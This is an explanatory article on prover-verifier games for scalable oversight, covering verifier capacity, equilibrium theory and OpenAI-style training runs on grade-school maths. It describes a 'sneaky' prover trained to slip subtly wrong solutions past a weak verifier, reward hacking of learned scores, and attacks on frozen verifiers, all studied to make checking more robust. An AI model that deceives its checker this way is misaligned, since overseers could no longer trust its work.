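# Verifier capacity and training stability in prover-verifier games

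## What is a prover-verifier game, and what do capacity and stability mean in it?

A prover-verifier game is a method of training two machine-learning models together so that one model's solutions become easy for the other to check. The prover, which is the stronger model but is not trusted, writes a solution to a problem. The verifier, which is trusted and usually much weaker, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. During training, the prover also tries to get wrong solutions past the verifier, and the verifier learns from those attempts.

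*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with small neural networks on toy tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to large language models at OpenAI, using grade-school mathematics. Whether training settles down or goes wrong seems to depend a good deal on the verifier's capacity. But researchers have limited that capacity in several ways, and they use "stable" for several different outcomes.

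### A worked example

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short account for general readers, follows one problem through training: Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? A correct solution calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 3 = 9 and her father's as 5 × 9 = 45.

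The same prover also wrote wrong solutions on purpose. An early one gets Shawna's age right but then gives 5 times 9 as 36. A later one gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Its multiplication is correct, but it misreads the problem, where "five times" applies to the father, not Shawna. A verifier that only rechecked the arithmetic would catch the early error, but to catch the later one it would have to compare each line with the wording of the question.

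The verifier reads a problem and one proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and outputs a number that Kirchner and colleagues call the solution's convincingness. An instruction assigns the prover one of two roles. The helpful prover earns reward for convincing correct solutions, and the sneaky prover for convincing incorrect ones. A solution is role-aligned if it is correct in the helpful role or incorrect in the sneaky role. Training alternates between the verifier and the prover, and a round is one phase of each.

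In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover always argued for the answer "yes", so the same prover was a helper when "yes" was true and an adversary when it was false.

In debate, a related method, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge, which fills the verifier's role, chooses between them. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier receives one solution at a time, without an opposing argument.

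### Completeness, soundness and legibility

A verifier is complete if it accepts correct solutions from the helpful prover. It is sound if no prover in the class considered can make it accept an incorrect one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. Checkability requires both properties and is defined relative to a particular verifier.

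The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) described a way of communicating a proof in which the recipient, the verifier, asks questions. The verifier is very likely to be convinced of a true statement and very unlikely to be convinced of a false one. It is honest but has limited computing power, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. This arrangement is useful because checking a solution often takes much less computation than finding one. For example, finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a proposed selection by adding it up.

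Anil and colleagues kept this division of labour but replaced the checking procedure, which a mathematician designs in an interactive proof, with one that a neural network learns. This network, the verifier, has to learn from a prover that is also changing, which causes most of the trouble with stability.

Neural networks make mistakes, so the definitions must allow for some error. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) uses the standard version with two error rates, ε_c and ε_s. The verifier must accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c when the prover is honest, and it must reject a false claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s whatever the prover does. The two rates must sum to less than 1. This rules out guessing, because a verifier that ignores its input and accepts with probability p has error rates of 1 − p and p, which sum to exactly 1.

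Kirchner and colleagues adapt the definitions to written solutions, which the verifier scores from 0 to 1. Completeness requires that the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct and scores 1. Soundness requires that every incorrect solution scores 0 if it comes from a prover in the same model family as the helpful one. They limit soundness to one family because they ask whether a verifier can trust models of a certain size, architecture and training. In practice they settle for a helpful prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of that prover's correct solutions, and a low rate of acceptance for wrong solutions that an adversary found with limited training.

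Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this version of completeness confuses the prover's accuracy with the checkability of its solutions. Under the 2024 definition, a prover that fails on some problems is incomplete even if its correct solutions are perfectly checkable. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct, and they treat accuracy separately. The objection seems right, and it implies that a fall in accuracy is not by itself a failure of checking.

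Legibility is how easily humans can judge whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues measured it by giving contractors 45 seconds per solution. Training only for correct answers can reduce legibility. OpenAI reports that evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a heavily optimised model as on those from less optimised models. Training for checkable solutions protects legibility but sacrifices some of the accuracy that training for correctness alone would achieve. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax.

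### Why anyone wants a weak verifier

Researchers choose a weak verifier because it stands in for a person, although a stronger one would presumably catch more mistakes. This is part of the wider problem of scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. If a small model can reliably check a large one, perhaps a human can check a model more capable than any human. Scalable oversight is still a research programme, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using its protocols in production.

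Small models are also cheaper to run at scale than human checkers, and they let an experimenter vary the gap between prover and verifier at will, which is impossible with a person. Whether they can stand in for humans is still an empirical question. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to small models carried over to humans, and they tested this on a single dataset of fairly easy problems.

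The game is also only useful if there is a gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition requires that the prover can solve the problem and that the verifier can't solve it alone. If the verifier could, it could ignore the prover's explanation, and the prover would have little incentive to write a good one.

### Ways of limiting capacity

Capacity is what the verifier can compute, and it depends on the verifier's size, architecture, pretraining and training data. Experimenters have mostly varied one of these and kept the others fixed.

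Kirchner and colleagues measured capacity by pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model on general text before the game begins. Prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, and the verifier's relative size is its pretraining compute divided by the prover's. This ratio was about one thousandth in their main runs. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) multiplied by the amount of training text. If a developer scales both together, a thousandfold gap in compute is only about a thirtyfold gap in parameters.

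Kim and Lee paired a prover built on Llama-2-7B with a verifier built on Qwen2-1.5B. The verifier has roughly a fifth of the prover's parameters, but different developers trained the two models on different data, so it isn't obvious where the pair belongs on the 2024 scale.

Other experiments limit the network's depth or width. Hammond and Adam-Day had small networks decide whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are the same graph with the points relabelled. The prover used five layers to process the graphs, and the verifier used two. A standard procedure for telling graphs apart, the Weisfeiler-Leman test, works in rounds, and a network's number of layers limits how many rounds it can imitate. They chose graph pairs that need more rounds than the verifier can imitate, which sets a theoretical limit on what it could achieve alone. In a second experiment, on checking computer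 programs, they used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. GPT-4o-mini is also the weaker model, but there is no comparable theoretical limit on what it could achieve alone.

The game can also hide part of the input from the verifier. In one task from Anil and colleagues, an image of 10 × 10 red and blue squares contains a small plus sign, and the verifier must determine the sign's colour while processing only part of the image. The prover's message specifies where to look. If there is no blue plus, the prover points to the patch that looks most like one, and a well-trained verifier rejects it.

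Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, limit the verifier's input in a similar way. A cooperative or an adversarial prover selects a few features of the input, and the verifier classifies from those alone or declines to answer. They point out that many problems have no perfectly complete and sound strategy when the selection has to be small. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, apply the same scheme to larger images, with recognisable concepts in place of pixels. Their verifier can be an expressive nonlinear network and still be weak, because it receives so little of the input.

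These limits are not interchangeable. If a verifier receives only a corner of an image, making the verifier larger does not give it the rest. A small language model that checks arithmetic already receives the whole problem and solution, so a wider view would add nothing. A finding that verifiers work well with a thousandth of the prover's compute therefore does not help us choose how many layers to use or how many pixels to hide.

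The same model can be an adequate verifier in one subject and a poor one in another, depending on what it knows. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested a verifier with fixed weights on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found strong results in chemistry and physics, where the verifier knew enough to keep challenging the prover.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) studies nested oversight, in which trusted models oversee stronger ones that then become the overseers in the next step. It measures the capability gap between the overseer and the model it oversees in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. At the same general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% for debate but 10.0% for a game about finding backdoors in code. How well a weak overseer does therefore depends about as much on the task as on the capability gap.

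### What "stable" can mean

The prover is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several solutions, each one receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward solutions become more likely. Part of the reward is the verifier's output, which is a learned score. Learned scores are imperfect, and with enough training a prover tends to find text that scores well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking, or goodharting. A common safeguard is KL regularisation, a penalty that grows as the prover's distribution of outputs moves away from the starting model's. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty.

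Within a single round, a run is stable if the helpful prover's accuracy does not collapse. The sneaky prover's accuracy should fall, since its task is to be wrong. Some decline in the helpful prover is also normal. Even in a run that Kirchner and colleagues considered successful, it got somewhat worse towards the end of each round, possibly because both roles share one set of weights. In a collapse, the solutions can degenerate into repetitive filler followed by a wrong answer.

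One measure of whether the verifier becomes harder to fool over several rounds is steps to exploit, the number of training steps a sneaky prover needs before its attack on a frozen verifier works. For their main attacks, Kirchner and colleagues required that 95% of the sneaky solutions be incorrect and that these score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A rising count is evidence that the verifier is getting harder to fool, but only by the kinds of attack that someone has tried.

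The strictest sense of stability is convergence to complete and sound checking, where neither player gains by changing its strategy. In the theory, this point is a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier commits first, knowing that the prover will respond as well as it can. Nobody can directly confirm that large networks have reached it.

Anil and colleagues approximated the test by freezing the verifier and then either training the prover further or optimising its messages directly. They did this because a verifier can reach high accuracy during training by learning to spot a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with the right answer. On a toy communication task, a verifier from the game rejected every false claim under this attack, while one trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none. A verifier that becomes good during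 training may also not stay good. On the image task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and the published figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs.

A run can pass one of these tests and fail another, so measuring accuracy alone can be misleading. When Kirchner and colleagues gave the verifier as much pretraining compute as the prover, the provers reached high accuracy, but the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds and the solutions were hard to read.

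Kim and Lee call their training stable based on two rounds. Their prover rewrites another model's solution, and it learned to keep that model's answer almost every time, which is good evidence that accuracy held up. Their sneaky prover needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, but this is only one data point on robustness. Neither result establishes whether the training converges.

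## When does theory say the game converges to reliable checking?

A training run can only settle on reliable checking if that outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither model gains by changing its behaviour. This depends largely on which model commits to its behaviour first. It is harder to determine whether gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, reaches such an equilibrium, and the theoretical results on this are weaker.

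### Two losses and eight orders of play

In Anil and colleagues' game, every problem has a true answer of yes or no. The verifier reads the problem and the prover's message, then outputs a probability that the answer is yes. Training tries to minimize a loss for each player, averaged over problems. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true answer, and the prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier gave to "yes".

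Suppose the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the true answer is yes, both players have a loss of 0.11 (using natural logarithms). If the true answer is no, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.30. The game is therefore not zero-sum.

Choosing a strategy here means fixing a network's weights. The prover or the verifier can choose first, or they can choose at the same time. The problem itself can come before, between or after their choices, which gives eight orders of play. For each order, Anil and colleagues determined whether a complete and sound protocol is always an equilibrium and whether every equilibrium is complete and sound.

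| Order | Reliable checking is always an equilibrium | Every equilibrium is reliable | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Both at once, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, then both at once | No | No | Trivial verifier |
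| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

The trivial verifier appears whenever the verifier's weights are chosen after the problem is fixed. The weights can then be set to always output the right answer to that problem, without the verifier learning to check anything. Ordinary training mostly avoids this because the same weights have to work for many problems.

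Flood-the-zone happens when the prover commits first and the verifier adapts to it. The prover sends messages that carry no information, so the verifier has to guess. Informative messages would help the verifier accept true claims and reject false ones, but the prover is trained to get a "yes" every time. Under a logarithmic loss, a near-certain rejection raises the prover's loss more than a near-certain acceptance lowers it, so uninformative messages give it a lower loss overall.

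The coordination problem arises when the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time. If the verifier ignores all messages, the prover gains nothing by sending good ones, and if the messages are useless, the verifier has no reason to read them. This is a Nash equilibrium with no checking, because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

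Committing first lets the verifier avoid the coordination problem. If its rule is incomplete or unsound, either no message can get some true claim accepted or some message could get a false claim accepted, so the verifier's loss is above zero. If the verifier switched to a complete and sound rule, the prover would respond with proofs that satisfy it, and the loss would fall to zero. The original rule was therefore not an equilibrium. Under simultaneous play, the same switch might not reduce the loss, because the prover's messages would stay the same.

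This argument works only if the verifier can compute a complete and sound rule. Anil and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and it is the first of several places where the theory assumes the verifier has enough capacity.

They also show that every verifier-leading equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Their practical plan is therefore to look for a Nash equilibrium with ordinary training, then test whether it is also verifier-leading.

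However, the right leader depends on the protocol. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has the prover, Alice, lead and an estimator, Bob, follow. An Alice who always gives correct answers wins against any Bob, however much computation he uses, so she can safely commit first. The soundness proof must construct a Bob who needs not much more computation than Alice, and it does this by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, which is possible only once her strategy is fixed. By contrast, *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) has the judging side lead. In its idealised model, a generator first commits to how readily it accepts evidence, then helpful and sneaky searchers respond. The sneaky searcher is central to determining the acceptance threshold.

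### The erasure channel, with numbers

Anil and colleagues worked out the effect of the order in a game small enough to solve by hand, the binary erasure channel. An input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier cannot see x and has to judge from one message whether it is 1, while the prover always argues that it is. The prover can send "1" only when x is 1 and "0" only when x is 0, but it can send an erasure for either input. A sound verifier should accept "1" and reject everything else.

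Let a be the probability that the prover sends "1" when x is 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when x is 0. So a measures how often the prover gives an honest proof, and b how often it admits that it has none. Label smoothing of strength λ keeps the verifier's probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. For given values of a and b, the verifier's best acceptance probabilities are:

- q₁ = (1 + λ) / (1 + 2λ) after the message "1"
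- q₀ = λ / (1 + 2λ) after the message "0"
- q₂ = [1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)] / [(2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ)] after an erasure

With λ = 0.05 and a = b = 0.5, these are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.50. The last is 0.50 because erasures come equally often from both inputs.

The prover's loss, added over the two inputs, is

L = −a log q₁ − b log q₀ − (2 − a − b) log q₂.

Under simultaneous play, the prover treats the verifier's current probabilities as fixed. The gradient of L with respect to a is log q₂ − log q₁, or about −0.65, so raising a lowers the loss and honest proofs become more common. The gradient with respect to b is about +2.40, so b falls and the prover stops reporting that it has no proof. Eventually a reaches 1. Erasures then come only from x = 0, and the verifier learns to reject them.

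A prover that leads also accounts for how the verifier will adjust. If it raises a from 0.5 to 0.6, fewer erasures come from x = 1, and the verifier's acceptance of an erasure drops from 0.50 to about 0.45, which hurts the prover whenever it sends an erasure. This adds about 0.91 to the gradient, which becomes +0.26, so honest proofs now become rarer. Both a and b fall to 0, and the prover sends only erasures.

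The prover's loss at that point is 1.39, compared with 3.14 under the honest protocol, where nearly all of the loss comes from rejections when x is 0. The prover does better at that point because its loss is logarithmic. If its loss were the probability of rejection, it would be the same in both cases, because the verifier accepts half the time on average in each.

Under simultaneous play, the game converges to reliable checking from any starting point where the prover gives every available message some probability. This is a strong guarantee, but the game is designed to include a proof that nobody can forge. A mathematics problem in ordinary language may not have such a proof that a small model can recognise.

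### Attacks on a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues ran their frozen-verifier tests on small networks trained on a 16-message version of this task and on FindThePlus, the task with the coloured plus sign. One test trains the prover further (for 500 steps on the erasure channel), which matches the order verifier, prover, problem. The other optimises the prover's messages directly, which matches the order verifier, problem, prover, so the two attacks test both reliable orders.

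The verifier trained in the game had a recall of 1.0 on both the erasure channel and FindThePlus, meaning it accepted every true claim. On the erasure channel, its reported precision was 1.0 under both attacks, a further-trained prover and optimised messages. On FindThePlus, its precision was 1.0 against the further-trained prover and 0.99 against optimised messages. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover had a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0 in every test.

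That zero seems to be specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. It cannot be precision in the usual sense, the share of accepted claims that are true, because a verifier that accepts every true claim has a precision of at least 0.5 when there are equal numbers of true and false claims. The captions to the results also use the word "specificity", and the figures make sense if they measure it.

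These are good results for the game, although the FindThePlus figures come from a favourable checkpoint and run. Anil and colleagues also caution that some wrong proofs may fool the verifier but be hard for an optimiser to find.

### The theorem for written solutions

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover has to find an answer as well as argue for it, so they prove a new theorem. Their verifier minimises its average scoring error on an equal mix of helpful and sneaky solutions. The prover's reward, r(v, q), depends on the verifier's score v and on q, which is 1 if the solution is role-aligned and 0 if not. The theorem places two conditions on this reward:

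- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so any role-aligned solution earns more than any misaligned one.
- r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂, so a role-aligned solution earns more if it is more convincing.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. Under that assumption, a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they and some sneaky prover form a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads.

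One direction of the proof is short. If checking is complete and sound, the helpful prover's solutions are correct and score 1, the maximum. Every wrong solution scores 0, so the sneaky prover cannot do better by choosing a different one, and it would do even worse with a correct one. The verifier makes no errors, so it cannot do better by changing its strategy either.

The other direction starts from an equilibrium in which the verifier's loss is zero. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by substituting a correct solution, so it gets every problem right. If the verifier gave one of those correct solutions less than the maximum score, its loss would be above zero. And if any wrong solution scored above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it to increase its reward. Each case contradicts the assumption of a zero-loss equilibrium, so the checking must be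 complete and sound.

At an equilibrium the verifier does as well as it can, but its loss is zero only if some available verifier can score every solution correctly. Kim and Lee, whose proof for their own version of the game closely follows this one, explicitly say that such a verifier exists, "namely, a perfect classifier". With this assumption, the theorem no longer accounts for limits on the verifier's capacity.

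A verifier that already has every correct answer trivially meets the requirement. It can score each solution 1 or 0 by comparing only the final answer with its own. Checking is then complete and sound even if the solutions are unreadable, so Theorem 1 does not establish that they will be legible. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of the game excludes this verifier, but Theorem 1 does not.

A verifier that is too weak causes the opposite problem. If the verifier can only recheck arithmetic, it cannot tell the correct solution to the problem about Aliya from the sneaky one, which misreads the question but multiplies correctly. Under a logarithmic loss, its best option is to score both 0.5. Neither prover can then improve its position, so the game is at an equilibrium where wrong solutions score as well as right ones.

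We therefore cannot use Theorem 1 to decide how large a verifier should be. It applies to verifiers that are already capable enough, and a verifier with the wrong kind of capability satisfies it even when the prover gives no useful explanation.

### Allowing for mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day point out that perfect soundness also limits the 2021 game to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a fast checker can confirm without error. Interactive proofs that tolerate some error reach PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. PSPACE contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger.

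Their Proposition 7 states that equilibria and valid protocols no longer correspond once the verifier may err. A protocol now counts as valid if its two error rates sum to less than 1. In their counterexample, the input is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the true answer is yes for odd inputs. One verifier strategy accepts the message "0" with probability 3/8, "1" always and "2" with probability 5/8. This strategy forms a valid protocol with a prover that sends "1" for odd inputs and "0" for even ones, because true claims always pass and no available prover strategy gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. But the protocol is not an equilibrium, because on input 2 the prover can raise its chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending "2" instead of "0".

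So a valid protocol need not be an equilibrium. The other half of the proposition, that an equilibrium need not be valid, matters more for safety, but the published example of it contains a mistake. In the stated equilibrium, the prover sends "3" on input 3, which the verifier sometimes rejects. Another of the prover's strategies differs only in sending "1" on that input, which the verifier always accepts. The stated point is not an equilibrium because the prover would do better by switching to that strategy.

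The conclusion is still right, as a simpler case shows. Suppose two common kinds of false claim each make up 49% of problems, while one rare true claim and one rare false claim each make up 1%. The verifier can randomise among three rules. Rule A errs only on the first common kind, rule B errs only on the second, and rule C errs only on the two rare claims. An even mix of A and B is valid, because it always accepts the true claim and accepts each false claim at most half the time. But the mix with the lowest average logarithmic loss uses rule C 96% of the time, because the rare claims count for little in the average. It therefore rejects the true claim with probability 0.96 and accepts the rare false claim with the same probability.

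Hammond and Adam-Day fix this by replacing averages with worst cases. Their protocol also lets the verifier ask questions over several messages. The verifier minimises the sum of its worst error rate on true claims and its worst error rate on false ones, while the prover minimises the first rate minus the second. In the case above, the verifier's loss would make it abandon rule C. They state in Theorem 8 that, if a valid protocol exists, a pair of strategies is valid exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium.

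The approximation is loose. If the best protocol has a total error of 0.1, the theorem allows the prover to fall short of its best response by up to 0.9. The theorem is therefore more useful for characterising valid protocols than for predicting where training will end up. Worst-case loss is also difficult to train on, because a finite set of examples can only show the worst case in that set. Hammond and Adam-Day propose either assuming that the problem is regular enough for this not to matter or adding an adversary that can produce any problem. They acknowledge that their experiments omit some of these more advanced methods.

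### Which model should learn faster?

Two convergence results seem to conflict on which player should learn faster to reach a good equilibrium. Anil and colleagues' proof for the erasure channel assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so that its acceptance probabilities are always the best response to the current messages. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) have the leader learn more slowly than the follower. When the verifier leads, the prover should therefore learn faster, as Hammond and Adam-Day conclude.

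The 2021 result covers only one tiny game, but in that game training reaches the good protocol from almost any starting point. Fiez and colleagues cover a wide class of smooth games, but training generally has to start close enough to the equilibrium. Their full guarantee, that any stable resting point is a Stackelberg equilibrium, holds only in zero-sum games. In other games, training can cycle or settle somewhere that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Prover-verifier games are not zero-sum, since the players share an interest in true claims.

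In their method, the leader's update also includes a term for how the follower will respond to the leader's next change. When the verifier leads, calculating this term involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day call this intractable for large provers.

That extra term explains most of the apparent conflict. In a zero-sum game, it vanishes once the follower is playing its best response, because a small change in the follower's behaviour then has no first-order effect on its own loss, and so none on the leader's. A player can therefore become the leader just by learning more slowly. Fiez and Ratliff (2020) proved a practical version of this for zero-sum games in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*. If the follower's learning rate exceeds the leader's by a large enough finite factor, ordinary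 gradient steps are stable at a well-behaved resting point exactly when it is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. With equal rates, gradient steps can settle at points that are not equilibria of any useful kind.

In the erasure channel, the term does not vanish. It equals 0.91, which changed the prover's gradient from −0.65 to +0.26. If the game were zero-sum, the slow prover would be the leader, and a leading prover floods the zone instead of sending honest proofs. The prover ends up sending honest proofs here only because its update omits the term. A fast verifier is therefore safe in this game as long as the prover does not anticipate how the verifier will react.

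More recent work on language models keeps the slow leader and fast follower. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) trains two models to find comparisons on which a group of learned preference models disagree. The leader learns to write a response that provokes little disagreement, and the follower learns to write an alternative that provokes as much as possible. With penalties that keep both players near their starting models, the game has a single equilibrium, and the players' distance from it shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The game is zero-sum, and the proof applies to a version that stores every probability in a table, not to neural networks.

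Kirchner and colleagues' training fits neither speed rule. They train one model for a whole phase while the other stays frozen, and they train the verifier against provers from earlier rounds without accounting for how the next prover will adapt. They say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks, and they aim for an approximate, local one.

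## How are language models trained in this game, and what does a successful run look like?

In each round, Kirchner and colleagues train a new verifier and then train a prover against it. The prover's solutions become training data for the next verifier.

### The training procedure

Before the game, the researchers lightly finetuned both models on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and some of the training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They also added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT so that a lack of data would not limit training. Some of the generated answers may be wrong, but using them in place of real ones did not noticeably change accuracy on the original test set.

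The researchers split the problems at random into two halves, one for each model, so the prover and verifier never train on the same problem during the game. A program marks each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one, so a solution with a faulty step but the right final answer counts as correct.

In round 0, the verifier trains on solutions from the starting prover, which the researchers prompt with a few worked examples. In later rounds, solutions from more recent provers replace some of these. Each earlier round contributes an equal share, half of it correct and half incorrect. The number of solutions per problem stays the same, but later verifiers get more varied ones.

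The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any real number. It trains on pairs of solutions, z₁ and z₂, to the same problem x, and minimises

L = −E[log σ(s · (V(x, z₁) − V(x, z₂)))] + λ E[V(x, z)²].

- E is an average over problems and sampled solutions.
- s is 1 if only z₁ is correct, −1 if only z₂ is correct, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.
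- λ sets the strength of the second term.

The published formula omits the first minus sign. This must be a mistake, because the accompanying text describes making the correct ranking more likely.

Suppose the verifier gives a correct solution to the problem about Aliya a score of 1.5 and an incorrect one −0.5. σ turns the difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88, so the first term is 0.13. If the scores were swapped, the term would be 2.13. A pair with s = 0 contributes 0.69 whatever the scores are, so the verifier learns nothing from comparing two correct or two incorrect solutions.

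The second term keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the verifier could add 100 to both scores in the example and the loss would not change.

The first term trains the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem, but the definitions of completeness and soundness require more than that. A sound verifier has to reject a wrong solution even when there is no correct one to compare it with. The centring term partly makes up for this, because on a balanced set of solutions it tends to push the scores of correct ones above zero and those of incorrect ones below. In preliminary experiments, Kirchner and colleagues got similar overall dynamics from cross-entropy, a standard loss computed on each solution separately. They chose the comparison loss for engineering convenience.

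The prover then trains on the other half of the problems with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem, it gets the helpful or sneaky role at random. Both prompts ask for a detailed explanation of every step. The sneaky prompt also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and warns of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. In the main runs, a solution earns reward if it fits its role and scores above the average of the prover's other attempts at that problem.

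At the end of each round, the researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training mixture and reset both models to their original weights. Any improvement in the verifier between rounds must therefore come from the mixture.

### What happens in a successful run

The main run uses a verifier with a relative size of 10⁻³. Within each round, the average score rises steadily for both the helpful and sneaky provers. The helpful prover's accuracy also mostly rises, until a late dip, while the sneaky prover's accuracy falls. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually score at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones.

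This takes longer in later rounds, and the sneaky prover's accuracy also takes more training steps to fall below 10%. According to OpenAI, an exploit stops working once examples of it have entered the verifier's training data, so the next prover has to find another. The helpful prover also becomes more accurate over the rounds. These dynamics do not seem to depend on extra finetuning on mathematics, since Kirchner and colleagues saw qualitatively similar ones when they started from models without it.

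The sneaky prover's mistakes also change between rounds. In one round 0 problem, a student has three hours for three exams and spends 45 minutes on one and 90 on another, and the prover has to find the time left for the third. It adds 45 and 90 to get 110, converts three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracts 110 from 150 to get 33. In a problem from late in round 3, the prover has to find the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is to calculate 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough.

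Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the validity of small parts of each sneaky solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low. The errors had become more concentrated, and GPT-4 could still find them. Some late solutions are plainly bad. One from round 3 counts 14 days from the start of November to the end of February and gives 70 ÷ 75 as 16.67.

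The helpful prover's solutions become more explicit. Before the game, the prover solves the problem about Aliya in two short sentences. By round 5, it restates Aliya's age, introduces each calculation and repeats the result at the end.

For the main run, Kirchner and colleagues chose how much each earlier round contributes to the verifier's data by checking, at a relative size of 10⁻³, whether robustness increased over rounds. The increase at that size is therefore partly a result of this selection. It shows that the procedure can work, but is weaker evidence that it would work as well without tuning.

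### Testing the effect of shared weights

The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with two prompts, so training it in one role also changes how it behaves in the other. This may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dips late in each round.

Shared weights could also make the verifier look more robust than it is. The sneaky prover might take longer to fool the verifier in later rounds because its training in the helpful role hinders it, even if the verifier is no more robust.

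To check this second possibility, the researchers froze the verifiers from five rounds and trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role. They ran three attacks on each verifier. The first used the reward from the main run, and the second used one that gave a fixed penalty to any solution that did not fit the role. The third rewarded only the verifier's score, regardless of correctness. They counted this third attack as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

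The number of steps needed to find an exploit generally increased over the rounds under all three attacks, which is good evidence that shared weights do not explain the whole increase. But the verifier in the main run was still not secure, because the first and third attacks kept finding exploits until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues say the tests are far from complete and suggest adding standard attacks from research on adversarial robustness.

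The sneaky-only attacks also don't explain the late dip. Testing that would require a run with only the helpful role and the same verifier reward.

Another test, balanced best-of-n, measures how well the verifier judges the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. The researchers collect n solutions to a problem, half correct and half incorrect, and check whether the one the verifier scores highest is correct. A verifier that scores at random would succeed half the time for any n. A larger n makes the test harder in one respect, because a single wrong solution with an unusually high score is enough to cause a failure.

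Balancing correct and incorrect solutions matters because the helpful prover improves over the rounds. Without balancing, more of its solutions would be correct in later rounds, so even a random choice would succeed more often. To get enough of each, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per test problem and left out problems with too few correct or incorrect ones.

Accuracy on this test increased over the rounds. However, each verifier judged solutions from the prover of its own round, so both models changed at once. The verifier may have become a better judge, or the prover's solutions may have become easier to judge. Either would be progress towards checkability, but only the first would be an improvement in the verifier.

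### Training for correctness alone

As a baseline, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover with PPO but no verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became more accurate than the game's helpful prover, which improved about half as much, according to OpenAI. The baseline's accuracy dropped sharply at around 8,000 steps, when its solutions reached the maximum length.

The prover's solutions had been getting longer because it had started to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training, they were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Contractors judged samples from steps 3,000 and 7,000 more slowly and less accurately than solutions from the starting model. The decline was largest on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

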